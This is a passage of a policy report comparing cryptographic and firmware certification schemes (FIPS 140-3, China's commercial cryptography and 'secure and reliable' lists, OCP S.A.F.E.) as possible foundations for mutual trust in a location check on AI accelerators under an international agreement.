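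The shared text also permits national differences. A *validation authority*, the body that runs a scheme, may replace the annexes on approved algorithms, key generation and authentication, and may add, alter or delete tests. NIST does all of this through its own publications. It can also change its interpretation quickly, as when it issued new guidance on random number generators on 20 November 2026 (NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*).

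Japan has run its own validation scheme based on ISO/IEC 19790 since 2007. Its approved algorithms include Camellia, a Japanese cipher that NIST does not approve, so a module that relied on Camellia could pass in Japan but fail in the United States. South Korea has gone further and pressed vendors to use Korean ciphers in products for its government. Malaysia and Indonesia also base their national schemes on the standard.

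No general treaty obliges these governments to accept one another's certificates in the way the CCRA does for Common Criteria. In 2012 NIST named Japan, South Korea, India and several European countries as partners in its work on cryptographic modules, but this technical cooperation did not include a promise to recognise certificates.

Because the annexes can be swapped, two rivals could agree on the physical requirements, which depend little on national preference, and keep separate lists of algorithms. The root of trust could then sign every number twice, once with an algorithm from each list. A forger would have to break both, so neither state would depend on an algorithm that it suspected the other of weakening. This would make the root of trust larger, with more code to examine and more places for a mistake.

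### Acceptance outside North America

Most foreign acceptance of FIPS certificates comes from private-sector rules. The payment card industry allows banks to protect PINs with devices validated at Level 3 or devices it has approved itself. For software signing, browser makers and certificate authorities have agreed to accept a module validated at Level 2 or one with a suitable Common Criteria certificate. A European standard for companies that issue digital certificates allows FIPS, ISO/IEC 19790 or Common Criteria.

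In each case the certificate is one of several options, and whoever wrote the rules can remove it. Governments are more cautious when legal force or state secrets are involved. The EU generally requires a Common Criteria evaluation for devices that create its strongest class of electronic signature. Pakistan's new security standards follow FIPS 140, but this does not commit Pakistan to accepting American certificates issued under it.

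Some Chinese companies seek FIPS validation. On 30 November 2026 the programme's queue included Alibaba's cloud business, the security-token maker Feitian and the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision. Each had let an accredited laboratory test its module and send the results to American and Canadian officials. They have a commercial motive, since many customers outside government also ask for validation. Their modules are ordinary cryptographic products, and disclosing their details reveals much less than disclosing the design of an AI chip would.

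Hikvision's submission also shows that trust in a module is separate from trust in its maker. American law bars federal agencies from buying the company's cameras, and a certificate would not lift the ban. The programme can confirm that Hikvision's software encrypts correctly while Washington still treats the company as a security threat. Beijing could likewise accept that an American accelerator's root of trust signs correctly and still keep the chip out of government systems.

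## How does China certify chips and cryptographic products?

No single Chinese agency decides whether a chip is secure. Five regimes could apply, four of which test or rate products. China's internet regulator, the CAC, runs the fifth, the cybersecurity review, which ends in a decision about a purchase and produces no certificate.

| Regime | Authority | Measured against | Scope | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
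| Commercial cryptography certification | State Cryptography Administration (SCA) and the market regulator | GM/T 0028 and other cryptographic standards | Products that encrypt, sign or manage keys | Voluntary for most sales, compulsory for some products and users |
| Product evaluation | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC) | GB/T 18336, the Chinese edition of Common Criteria | IT products, Chinese or foreign | Voluntary |
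| "Secure and reliable" lists | CNITSEC and the National Secrecy Science and Technology Evaluation Center | The centres' own guide | Processors, AI chips, operating systems, databases, printer controllers | Voluntary to enter, but state buyers treat the lists as a catalogue |
| Critical network equipment | CAC and three other agencies | Mandatory national standards | Large routers, switches, servers and industrial controllers, plus security products such as firewalls | Compulsory before sale |
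| Cybersecurity review | CAC | Broad risk factors, no technical standard | Infrastructure purchases that may affect national security | Compulsory once it applies |

Only the "secure and reliable" lists have a category for AI accelerators, but the cryptographic regime could still cover an accelerator's root of trust as a security chip or cryptographic module.

### Is cryptographic certification voluntary?

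The State Council's (国务院) 2023 regulations, *商用密码管理条例*, define commercial cryptography as cryptography that protects information that is not a state secret. China used to control it tightly. Li and Liu (2015), in *Introduction to the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China*, explained that vendors needed a certificate to sell a device in China if encryption was its core function, and that the rules barred foreign encryption products. Software was exempt. The cryptography regulator both tested the products and issued the certificates.

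The National People's Congress' *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019) replaced this approval system from January 2020. Under Article 25, the state encourages vendors to seek testing and certification but does not generally require it. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, called the new scheme voluntary. But in 2025 SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, described the same certification on a single page as both mandatory before sale and a "National Voluntary Certification".

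Two catalogues are easy to confuse because their names are similar. The first lists cryptographic products that vendors can have certified but may also sell without a certificate. It began with 22 categories in 2020, gained six in 2022 and four in March 2025, and includes encrypted-connection devices, digital signature servers and trusted modules.

The second is the catalogue of critical network equipment and specialised security products. Article 26 of the law requires regulators to add to it cryptographic products that affect national security, the economy or the public interest. Vendors may sell the cryptographic products in this catalogue only after a qualified institution has tested and certified them (Zhao, 2020).

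The 2023 regulations kept both rules and also put duties on users. Where the law requires an operator of critical infrastructure to protect a system with commercial cryptography, the operator must use certified products. 傅, 周 and 谭, lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons who advise companies on foreign cryptographic products, write in *企业数字化转型过程中涉及境外商用密码产品的合规之道* that similar duties apply to networks at level three or above in China's Multi-Level Protection Scheme, which grades networks by the harm a breach would cause.

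Certification is therefore compulsory when the product is in the second catalogue or the user falls under one of these duties, and voluntary otherwise. A start-up that trains a model on imported accelerators in its own building would normally need no certificate for the chips' root of trust, but a state-owned bank that relied on the same chips to protect customer records might need one. SESEC notes that banks already demand certificates from their suppliers and the car industry increasingly does, while other sectors have not yet asked for them.

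国家密码管理局's *商用密码应用安全性评估管理办法* (2023), the SCA's rules on assessing cryptography in use, require operators of important systems to have the cryptography in those systems assessed regularly, even if the products they use are certified. Assessors check whether the cryptography complies with the rules, works correctly and protects the system effectively. This goes further than a FIPS certificate, which does not cover how the owner later installs the module.

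### GM/T 0028 and FIPS 140-3

China's main standard for cryptographic modules is GM/T 0028. The SCA issued the current edition on 27 December 2024, and it took effect on 1 July 2025, according to *GM/T 0028-2024 English PDF*, a catalogue entry from a seller of translated standards. Like FIPS 140-3, GM/T 0028 is based on the international standard ISO/IEC 19790.

| | GM/T 0028 | FIPS 140-3 |
|---|---|---|
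| Relation to ISO/IEC 19790:2012 | The 2014 edition redrafted it and declared itself "non-equivalent" | Adopts it by reference, with NIST's own annexes |
| Structure | Four levels and eleven areas in the 2014 edition | Four levels and eleven areas |
| Signatures | SM2 | RSA, ECDSA, ML-DSA and others |
| Hashing | SM3 | SHA-2, SHA-3 |
| Encryption | SM4 | AES |
| Randomness | Chinese test specifications, GM/T 0005 and GM/T 0062 | A separate validation of the entropy source |
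| Laboratories | Institutions that the SCA has recognised | Laboratories that NIST has accredited |
| Authority | SCA and China's market regulator | NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |
| Usual term of a certificate | Five years | Five years |

Their common source makes the two standards easy to compare, but their levels aren't interchangeable. Chinese standards bodies use "non-equivalent" for a text that departs from the international one without marking every change. An American official therefore cannot assume that a Chinese Level 3 matches an American Level 3, and would have to compare the requirements clause by clause. The texts may also diverge further. The SCA issued its new edition before ISO/IEC published its 2025 revision, so the Chinese text can reflect at most a draft of that revision.

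The Chinese scheme may have been stricter in one respect. Li and Liu reported in 2015 that a draft standard already recommended protection against power measurement for security chips at Level 2. FIPS 140-3 still does not require it.

The algorithms are the larger practical obstacle. A root of trust cannot meet the Chinese rules if it signs only with RSA, or earn a FIPS certificate if it signs only with SM2. Vendors know how to support both. Li and Liu note that the standard for Trusted Platform Modules, the security chips in most business computers, had already adopted SM2, SM3 and SM4, and that 4G mobile networks use the Chinese cipher ZUC.

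The joint profile sketched earlier for the timed location check allows only one valid signature per message. SM2 breaks this rule because the chip picks a fresh secret number *k* for each signature. If the chip supports both RSA and SM2 by signing every message with each, the SM2 signature reopens the leak that the rule was meant to close.

The device that the host places between the network and the chip could close it. SM2 is a form of elliptic-curve cryptography, in which it is easy to multiply a public point *G* by a secret number but infeasible to recover the number from the result.

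1. The chip picks a secret number *k₀* and sends the device the point *R₀ = k₀G*.
2. The device replies with a random number *h*.
3. The chip signs using *k = k₀ + H(R₀, h)*, where *H* is a hash function.
4. Anyone who holds the chip's public key can work out the point *kG* from a finished SM2 signature. The device checks that this point equals *R₀ + H(R₀, h)G*, and only then sends the signature on.

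Because the chip commits to *k₀* before it receives *h*, it cannot steer the final *k*. Some makers of hardware wallets, which hold cryptocurrency keys, already use a similar exchange with ECDSA, the NIST-approved counterpart of SM2. A dishonest chip could still leak a little information by refusing to sign, but the host would notice repeated refusals. The joint profile would have to allow either a unique signature or this exchange.

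The mismatch will probably outlast SM2. SM2 is as vulnerable to quantum computers as RSA, and in 2025 China began collecting proposals for its own quantum-resistant algorithms instead of simply adopting NIST's.

### Common Criteria in Chinese

CNITSEC evaluates products and systems, including foreign ones, on behalf of the state, according to its own guide for security service companies, *信息安全服务资质申请指南（安全工程类三级）* (2024). CNITSEC uses GB/T 18336, which atsec's *Update on the IT Security Standards in China* (2022) describes as identical to ISO/IEC 15408, the international text of Common Criteria. China has also adopted the matching evaluation methodology as a national standard.

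The paperwork would therefore look familiar to a Western vendor. CNITSEC's *分级文档编写指南 EAL5* (2017), a guide to the documents a developer must write for EAL5, begins with the Security Target. It covers conformity claims, threats, objectives and requirements in the usual Common Criteria order, then explains how the developer controls changes to the product. Engineers in Beijing and Bonn could read the joint profile for the timed location check and understand AVA_VAN.5 in the same way.

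A common text helps with the first acceptance test, that both states agree on the requirements, but not with the second, which concerns who does the evaluating. Western security researchers widely believe that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, runs CNITSEC. An American vendor that submitted a full EAL5 evidence package would be giving design documents to a body with those suspected ties, and American officials would have little reason to trust its verdict on a Chinese chip. China could make the same complaint about the American scheme's office at Fort Meade. China is also not a member of the CCRA, so no arrangement obliges other countries to accept CNITSEC's results.

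### The first lists of AI chips

CNITSEC's "secure and reliable" lists are a separate programme with a different purpose. On 26 May 2026, CNITSEC and the secrecy evaluation centre published the first list with a category for AI training and inference chips. DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026) lists nine chips, all at Level I and from Chinese designers: Huawei's Ascend 310 and 910, Alibaba's Zhenwu M530 and M890, and one each from Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads.

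Two well-known makers, Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin, were missing, according to Li (2026) in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List*. Their absence does not prove that their chips failed. An anonymous source quoted by the South China Morning Post, and cited in Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*, said that companies choose whether to submit products. The same article calls the lists a de facto procurement catalogue for government agencies and central state-owned enterprises.

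The evaluators open two application rounds a year and aim to finish within 90 working days, according to the Taiwanese news report *大陸9款國產AI晶片通過安全測評 寒武紀未在列* (聯合新聞網). Each result is valid for three years.

*从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位* (陶, 2026), a Chinese trade press article, reports that a further list in October placed Huawei's Ascend 950 at Level II and Kunlunxin's M100 at Level I. It also describes the first Level III results for general-purpose processors, including two from Loongson. The article wrongly calls the October list the first to separate out AI chips, so its other details need confirmation.

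The levels do not correspond to EALs. MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026) reports that evaluators judge the product and its developer on core technologies, security safeguards and long-term sustainability throughout the product's life. At Level III, according to 陶, they also consider whether the key steps of design, development and production took place in China, whether the vendor properly holds the intellectual property, and whether supply can continue.

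This approach reduces a host's fear of hidden functions by choosing who supplies the chip. If Chinese engineers designed a chip and a Chinese factory made it, no foreign designer could have planted a trigger. The policy is reasonable for a government that expects sanctions, but a rival learns almost nothing useful from the certification. An American official who read that the Ascend 950 had reached Level II would not learn how long a skilled team needs to extract its private key, or whether the chip could report false usage figures. An American chip would also be at a disadvantage, however well its vendor protected it, because the criteria reward domestic production.

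Some foreign chips may never be evaluated. Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers* relays a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that the government had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete would have to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The sources did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide.

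### Compulsory equipment checks and security reviews

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires certification or testing of critical network equipment before sale. The first catalogue, published that month, set thresholds for four kinds of equipment. A rack server is covered only if it has at least eight processors with 14 or more cores each and at least 256 GB of memory. A typical AI server has two general-purpose processors beside its eight accelerators, so it falls below the threshold despite being far more powerful. To cover AI hardware, the government would need to change the catalogue, which it could do by announcement without a new law.

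The CAC's reviews, by contrast, apply mainly when operators of critical infrastructure buy products or services that may affect national security. Under the rules, revised in 2022, reviewers consider factors such as the risk that someone could use the product to control or disrupt infrastructure and the risk that politics, diplomacy or trade could interrupt supply.

That last factor would be decisive for an American accelerator. Even if its root of trust resisted every attack, reviewers could refuse the purchase because Washington might later block replacement parts or firmware updates, a risk that no laboratory test could rule out. The reviewers also do not publish a technical report, so outside engineers had no findings to check when Micron failed its review in 2023. Similarly, when the CAC summoned Nvidia over the H20, it demanded an explanation and did not offer an evaluation that the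 chip could pass.

### How a foreign product gets through

An American vendor seeking a Chinese certificate for the cryptography in its accelerator would first have to check whether the product needed an import licence. The Cryptography Law requires licences only for cryptography that protects data by encryption and may affect national security or the public interest, and it exempts consumer products. A data-centre chip is not a consumer product, but it needs a licence only if the government's import list covers it.

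The vendor would then need a laboratory recognised by the SCA. 国家密码管理局's *商用密码检测机构管理办法* (2023), the SCA's rules for testing institutions, allow only recognised institutions to issue results with official standing. An applicant must be a legal entity at least two years old, with at least a year of security testing experience and a clean legal record. A company with foreign investors may apply if it also satisfies China's foreign investment laws, so a Western testing firm could in principle qualify through a Chinese subsidiary. The system is more open than in 2015, when no third-party laboratory could take part.

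The older system gives an idea of what evidence a Chinese evaluator expects. Li and Liu list a technical summary, a security design report, user guidance and any other material the regulator asked for. The regulator commented within 21 days. Once it was satisfied with the documents, the vendor brought in the product and explained its security design to a panel of eight to ten experts, at least half of them from outside the regulator. The result normally took four days. Products other than chips had to contain a certified chip, and the regulator would not certify an ordinary chip that ran the algorithms in software.

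The 2019 cryptography law promises foreign-invested companies equal treatment and forbids officials to force the transfer of cryptographic technology, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *China passes new cryptography law*. Article 31 also forbids officials to demand source code from vendors or laboratories. However, that ban covers only officials. A vendor may still have to show design documents to the laboratory to pass, which would worry a vendor that fears Chinese intelligence.

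傅 and colleagues observe that most foreign cryptographic products do not use the Chinese algorithms and so may be unable to pass. They advise companies to talk to a testing institution early. SESEC says the system is hard for foreign companies in practice because it has many indigenous requirements.

A successful vendor gets a certificate valid for five years. The vendor must report any change to the product, and the certifier may then conduct a further review, much as under Common Criteria.

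DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a European trade association, objected that almost every modern device uses some encryption, so a broad catalogue could cover nearly the whole industry. It asked China to certify only products whose core function is encryption, and to protect confidential information during testing. That rule would exempt accelerators, because their core function is computing. The exemption would suit Nvidia, but it would exclude from certification the one part of the chip on which a governance feature depends.

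DIGITALEUROPE also asked China to accept results from accredited foreign laboratories as equivalent to those of local ones. The 2023 rules on testing institutions instead require every laboratory to be recognized by the SCA.

### The dispute over compulsory certification

The same arguments had already led to a trade dispute. In January 2008, Chinese regulators announced that certification would become compulsory in May 2009 for 13 types of information security product, including firewalls, secure routers, intrusion detection systems and smart card operating systems. Vendors would have to submit their products to Chinese laboratories, and foreign companies feared they would have to hand over source code, which could reach competitors or intelligence agencies.

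The United States, the European Union and Japan objected repeatedly to China's certification rules, including in the World Trade Organization committee on technical barriers to trade. They argued that the rules went well beyond international practice and that commercial products did not normally need government certification. China answered that the products protected national security.

In April 2009, under pressure, China postponed the rules by a year, to May 2010, and limited them to products that government bodies bought. A foreign vendor that refused to show its code could still sell to private Chinese companies, but one that wanted government contracts had to accept testing by Chinese laboratories. The changes did not affect who tested the products or what evidence the laboratories could ask for.

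Since July 2023, however, vendors have had to get every security product in the critical equipment catalogue certified or tested before selling it to anyone. The catalogue lists 34 types of product, and several, such as firewalls, were on the 2008 list. The 2009 concession limited only one set of rules, and the government later used a different law to regulate sales to private buyers. A treaty that depended on access to a rival's evaluators would need to bind later legislation as well as the rules in force at signing.

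### Certificates that stop at the border

None of the Chinese regimes appears to accept a foreign security certificate in place of its own. A FIPS certificate does not exempt a module from Chinese testing, and CNITSEC is not required to give weight to a Common Criteria certificate from Germany. China is more flexible where secrets are not at stake. Its compulsory safety certification can use test reports from an international scheme for electrical equipment, so tests by a foreign laboratory may help show that a power supply is not a fire hazard.

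Western rules do not accept Chinese security certificates either. FIPS 140-3 and the CCRA have no provision for them, and the EU's scheme requires certification by a body approved under EU law.

Chinese *products* do pass Western evaluations. atsec, which has had an office in China since 2006, evaluated Oppo and Huawei phones that received Common Criteria certificates from Sweden and Italy in 2021 and 2022. It also tested encryption hardware from three Chinese companies for FIPS 140-2. Feitian, one of the Chinese companies in the FIPS 140-3 queue, helped draft the 2014 edition of GM/T 0028. Few Western vendors have had the same commercial reason to seek Chinese certification since Beijing began steering state buyers towards domestic suppliers.

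China's laboratories have some international standing. The country's accreditation service belongs to a worldwide arrangement whose members accept each other's judgments that a laboratory is competent. The service accredited atsec's Chinese office in 2010. The arrangement does not oblige any government to accept security certificates based on an accredited laboratory's tests.

Even that limited trust is shrinking. In May 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission, which relies on outside laboratories to check radio emissions from electronics, voted to exclude those that the Chinese government owns or controls. It is much easier for another laboratory to remeasure radio emissions than to recheck a claim that nobody can extract a private key.

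## What does an OCP S.A.F.E. firmware review establish?

Cloud companies have had a smaller version of the problem states face when they don't recognize each other's certificates. Several companies would audit the firmware of the same drive or processor, and few other customers saw the results, as Dark Reading's *OCP Launches SAFE to Standardize Firmware Audits* explained. Many audits also took place only once, at purchase, so nobody checked later patches. In October 2023 the Open Compute Project (OCP) launched the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme, or S.A.F.E., with backing from Microsoft and Google. Under S.A.F.E., a vendor commissions one review of its firmware and can show the result to every customer.

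### From the vendor to the short report

Suppose the vendor of the accelerator with the timed location check wants a review. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the process from the viewpoint of NCC Group, one of the firms that carry out the reviews.

1. *Hiring a reviewer.* The vendor chooses a firm from OCP's list of approved *security review providers* and agrees with it what the review will cover.
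2. *Threat model.* The vendor hands over design documents and circuit-board layouts, and makes its engineers available. The provider checks the vendor's list of possible attackers and attacks, or writes one if none exists.
3. *Code review.* The provider reads the firmware's source code, looking for mistakes in how the chip handles commands and uses cryptography. According to IOActive (2026), another provider, the basic review also covers the build environment, where an attacker could add code that does not appear in the source.
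4. *Report and retest.* The vendor receives a detailed private report, fixes what it chooses to fix, and the provider tests the fixes.
5. *Short-form report.* If the vendor asks for one, the provider signs a short file that programs can read. The file contains the firmware's hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the firmware, and a list of issues that remain unfixed.
6. *Publication.* The vendor decides whether to publish the short report in OCP's public repository. It can claim S.A.F.E. endorsement only if it does.

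The review provider can refuse to issue the short report if the vendor withheld too much information. But a vendor that dislikes the findings can keep them private, so a rival state cannot tell whether a device without a report did badly in a review or never had one.

The review can have one of three scopes, each including the previous one. *Open Compute Project*, by Tetrel, another provider, defines the scopes by what an attacker can reach.

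| Scope | What the attacker can reach | Question for the location check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything with a connection out of the chip, such as debug ports, external memory and the link to the server | Can the host load false firmware? |
| 2 | Connections between parts inside the device as well | Can the accelerator's other firmware reach the root of trust's private key? |
| 3 | The hardware itself, through induced faults or measurements of power use | Can the host extract the key from the chip? |

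According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, reviewers in Scopes 2 and 3 read the code that specifies the chip's circuits as well as the firmware. A vendor can mix scopes within one chip, for example by choosing Scope 3 for the root of trust and Scope 2 for the main processor. That would suit an accelerator, although neither scope shows that the factory built the circuits as specified.

### A review without a verdict

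A S.A.F.E. report gives assurance that a provider reviewed the firmware using a common approach. The review has no pass or fail result, and the customer has to decide whether the remaining issues matter. Kondziela and colleagues contrast this with Common Criteria and FIPS, which measure a product against explicit requirements.

OCP designates a device "S.A.F.E. Approved" once the review provider has submitted its report, and gives the vendor a logo to use. A device could therefore earn the logo even if the report lists a serious flaw.

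A customer can write its own rule, such as refusing any firmware with an unfixed issue of medium severity or worse, and have a program enforce it. Two rivals could likewise apply different rules to the same report, so they would not have to negotiate a single threshold. They would have to look carefully at the scores, however, because a score depends partly on how an attacker can reach the flaw. IOActive's short reports rate firmware issues on CVSS, a ten-point severity scale. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the network read a secret key scores 7.5, or "high". An otherwise identical flaw scores 4.6, or "medium", if the attacker needs physical access to the device.

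A cloud company might reasonably accept the second flaw because strangers cannot get into its building. For a location check, the second flaw is as bad as the first, since the host handles the chips every day. Hardware findings in Scope 3 are more useful because IOActive scores them with JIL, a points system that European smart-card evaluators use without assuming that the owner is honest.

### Matching the report to a running chip

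S.A.F.E. is strongest at showing which firmware a review covered. *Securing Hardware and Firmware Supply Chains*, a Microsoft article from about a year after the launch, explains how a customer can check a particular chip:

1. The customer queries the chip, and the root of trust returns a signed list of the hashes of the firmware it loaded.
2. The customer compares the list with the vendor's *reference integrity manifest*, a file containing the hashes of genuine firmware versions that work together.
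3. The customer verifies the provider's signature on the short report and looks for the same hashes there.
4. The customer reads the unfixed issues and decides whether to accept them.

The provider's signature also protects the customer if someone steals the vendor's signing key, because the thief's firmware would not match any report. The short reports were first issued in a general-purpose file format, but IOActive now issues them in CoRIM, a format designed for manifests. This should make it easier for one program to compare all three sources.

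The same query could also handle much of the location check. SPDM, the standard protocol for such queries, lets the sender include a random number, which the chip signs along with the hashes. If the sender timed the reply, one exchange would establish the chip's maximum distance and identify its firmware. Under the joint profile sketched earlier, each signed reply would include a version number. A hash would be better, because a vendor could give two different files the same version number.

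But the hashes come from the root of trust. If a factory had altered the root of trust, the chip could return the published hashes while running different firmware. S.A.F.E. therefore does not meet the fifth acceptance test, which requires that someone can show the delivered chip is the one evaluated. For its own data centres, Microsoft also records the public keys that each chip generates, starting at the factory, and tracks the chip through assembly and use until disposal. A register like this would expose a counterfeit, but not an altered chip with a registered key.

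The programme does better on the sixth acceptance test, which concerns updates. Any change to the firmware changes the hash, so an old report cannot be presented as a review of the new version. The vendor then gives the provider the changes, including the source code, and the provider reviews them and looks for side effects. IOActive expects follow-up reviews to need 75 to 90 per cent less code review than the first. That is a seller's forecast, but some saving is plausible because most of the code stays the same. A S.A.F.E. provider reads the new code even for a minor change, whereas under assurance continuity, the Common Criteria procedure for changed products, a certification body can accept such a change from the vendor's description alone.

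### The Caliptra review

The best example of a published review is NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) on version 0.9 of Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for use inside data-centre chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the Caliptra project. Microsoft commissioned the review, which NCC Group carried out in August and September 2023.

The reviewers examined three pieces of code: the permanent program that runs when Caliptra starts, a small second program that the first one loads, and the firmware that then provides services to the rest of the chip. Microsoft set the objectives, and several would matter for a location check:

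- *False firmware.* Nobody should be able to bypass the checks on new firmware.
- *Secret leakage.* Signing should not reveal the chip's unique secret through side effects such as power use.
- *Missing measurements.* Nobody should be able to leave a piece of firmware out of the chip's record of what it loaded.
- *Debug mode.* A chip opened up for debugging should not be able to present an identity that the vendor has vouched for.
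- *Induced faults.* Caliptra's defences against deliberate electrical or optical disturbance should be sound.

NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities, and the Caliptra team addressed them before publication. The firm published a full 71-page report as well as the short reports. The review is good evidence that outside reviewers can find flaws that specialists at several large companies have missed, but it doesn't show how many flaws the reviewers missed.

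The review also covered only one early version of Caliptra. According to Microsoft, Caliptra 2.0 has since added an accelerator for post-quantum cryptography, which the 2023 report does not cover. The three components NCC Group reviewed were all code, so the circuits were outside its main task. Microsoft relies on mathematical verification by outside firms and on published tests to check the circuits.

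### Which devices have a report

Publicly announced reports cover at least four products: Caliptra, a solid-state drive from SK hynix, and two open-source server firmware packages from AMI (2025). The SK hynix report that IOActive links to is about threat modelling, the stage before code review, so a rival state would need to check what each report covers before relying on it.

None of the four is an AI accelerator. The nearest case is AMD's Instinct MI300X. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023) reported that AMD was among the first companies to prototype publishing a short report, for the MI300X line. This does not show that AMD published a finished report, and the review firms' descriptions of their work do not mention one. The programme is open to accelerators, but there is still little evidence that a vendor of leading AI chips will publish its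 remaining flaws.

### Requirements arrive in 2026

For its first two years, S.A.F.E. had a method of review but no list of the properties a device should have. OCP released that list in January 2026 as version 1.0 of S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices). Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes a review service, describes S.O.L.I.D. as a baseline for all devices with extra requirements for particular types. An accelerator must also meet the requirements for system memory and the root of trust.

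Several requirements resemble parts of the joint profile. The vendor must sign production firmware with a post-quantum method, and the device must block rollback to older versions. The root of trust must measure the firmware and resist induced faults and side-channel attacks such as power measurement.

The requirements leave room for judgment. According to Tetrel, the vendor declares its own compliance and the S.A.F.E. provider checks the declaration. If the device misses a requirement, the provider records whether it is still secure and why. S.O.L.I.D. also requires a S.A.F.E. review with a published short report, but it does not rule out products with known vulnerabilities, which reviewers consider case by case.

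S.O.L.I.D. would need changes to meet the first acceptance test, that both states agree on the requirements. It sets out what cloud companies expect of the hardware they buy, but in a treaty a cloud company may be the host. For example, S.O.L.I.D. requires that a device let its owner easily erase private keys and other secrets when retiring it, which protects companies that sell old servers. Under a location agreement, a host could erase a chip's identity this way, report that it had scrapped the chip, and keep using it without any location check. The states would have to add a rule that inspectors see a chip destroyed before it leaves the register.

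S.O.L.I.D. has no category for location or usage reporting.

### Private reviewers

The second acceptance test is whether the relying state trusts the evaluators or has its own among them. A security firm that wants to become a provider assesses itself against published criteria. The OCP Foundation and the project's leaders then review the application, and the firm signs agreements and pays fees, according to Open Compute Project's *The OCP Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) Program*. The programme began with Atredis Partners, IOActive and NCC Group. By the time of the Microsoft article, a technical advisory committee had approved five more, all of which joined at the request of existing customers.

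Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E* lists two people from Google and one from Microsoft as the programme's contacts, but does not list the committee's members. Some companies also have more than one role. IOActive helped write the requirements for review providers and sells reviews as a provider itself. Microsoft helped found Caliptra, paid for its review and supplied one of the programme's leaders. Customers who trust these companies benefit from their expertise, but Beijing would see an American programme at every stage.

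In the process that Kondziela and colleagues describe, no official body repeats or checks the review. Under Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3, government staff examine the laboratory's report before a certificate is issued. Alfredo Pironti of IOActive says, "An SRP's [security review provider's] report is only worth the reputation behind it." A firm that carelessly missed a flaw would lose customers, but that risk may not be enough to make it resist pressure from its own government.

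Companies also give the programme force by requiring its reviews. Since 20 October 2025, Microsoft has required a S.A.F.E. review of at least Scope 1 every 12 months from firms that want it to sign certain start-up firmware, according to IOActive. Many computers will not run the firmware without that signature. Microsoft could change the rule at any time, and treaty partners would have no say in the decision.

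### Could a Chinese firm become a provider?

OCP's published steps for applicants don't mention nationality, and Chinese companies, including Alibaba, have been OCP members. A Chinese security firm could therefore apply. The programme requires providers to be independent, so its leaders from Google and Microsoft would have to decide whether a firm subject to Chinese intelligence law met that condition. American vendors might also worry that a Chinese reviewer would report unfixed flaws to the Chinese government. Since 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days, and it encourages researchers to report them too.

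Export rules are a harder obstacle than OCP's own rules. The United States controls technology for developing and producing advanced AI chips, so Nvidia would need a licence to send the circuit code for its accelerators to a reviewer in Shanghai. It might also need one for parts of the firmware source. Moving the reviewers to California would not solve the problem, because the rules generally treat showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen there as an export to China, unless the person is a permanent US resident.

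A Chinese provider could review Chinese chips without these licences, but Washington can already get a Chinese assessment of a Chinese product from China's own certification bodies. It would be more useful for a provider from each state to review the same chip. S.A.F.E. suits this technically, since both short reports would contain the same hash if the firms had reviewed the same firmware. The framework's documents are also public under a permissive licence (Open Compute Project, *OCP-Security-SAFE*, 2023), so two states could copy the method and approve providers themselves.

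### Can a rival repeat the review?

For open-source code, a rival may not need a provider. Chinese engineers can download Caliptra's firmware, circuit code and tests, and US export rules generally do not control material that anyone can obtain freely. They can confirm the fix for each of NCC Group's findings. If the build process gives the same result every time, they can also compile the firmware and check that its hash matches the one in a report.

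Open code meets the third acceptance test, that the relying state can repeat the finding, far better than a short report alone. IOActive's public reports leave out the names of the functions and modules in which it found flaws, so an outside engineer would not know where to look. Open code also gives the best chance of meeting the fourth test, the search for hidden functions. S.A.F.E. defines its scopes around outside attackers and does not ask providers to treat the vendor as an attacker, but with open code a suspicious state's own engineers can search for whatever they like.

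The same openness makes flaws easier for everyone to find, including attackers. An intelligence service that found a flaw in Caliptra could keep it secret and use it against every chip that contains the code. It would have to weigh that against the risk that others might find the flaw too and use it against its own country's chips. A joint team with a duty to report flaws would reduce the advantage of whoever found one first.

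Open code also covers only part of the chip. A vendor that adopts Caliptra connects it to a much larger design that usually remains secret, and a mistake in the connections can undo the protection. IOActive and Tetrel therefore audit vendors that want to use the Caliptra name, which Tetrel describes as reserved for implementations that meet the highest standard of security and correct function. But the auditor is again a private firm the vendor hired. A rival state that had read all of Caliptra's code would still need the vendor's own circuit code to check the connections.

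## Can evaluation find flaws and hidden functions in a chip?

In October 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed a flaw in the key-generation software that the German company Infineon supplied with its security chips. Many of the RSA keys it made were so weak that someone with the public key could work out the private key without touching the chip. The flaw, known as ROCA, had been present since at least 2012 in products with FIPS 140-2 validation and Common Criteria EAL5+ certificates, according to CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' web page.

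ROCA could have ruined the timed location check. The joint profile sketched earlier has each chip generate its own private key, and RSA is one of the suitable signature methods. A host state that found the flaw first could have used its chips' public keys to forge replies for every affected chip. But the weak keys had a recognisable pattern, and once the researchers had published it, the two states could have screened every key in the register with a simple program.

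### How long evaluators missed two flaws

The number of evaluations that missed ROCA is uncertain. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), the study behind the certificate database of that name, gives a rough minimum by linking the flaw directly to 16 Common Criteria certificates. Another 119 certificates refer to those 16, often because one product contains another, as when an identity card uses a certified chip.

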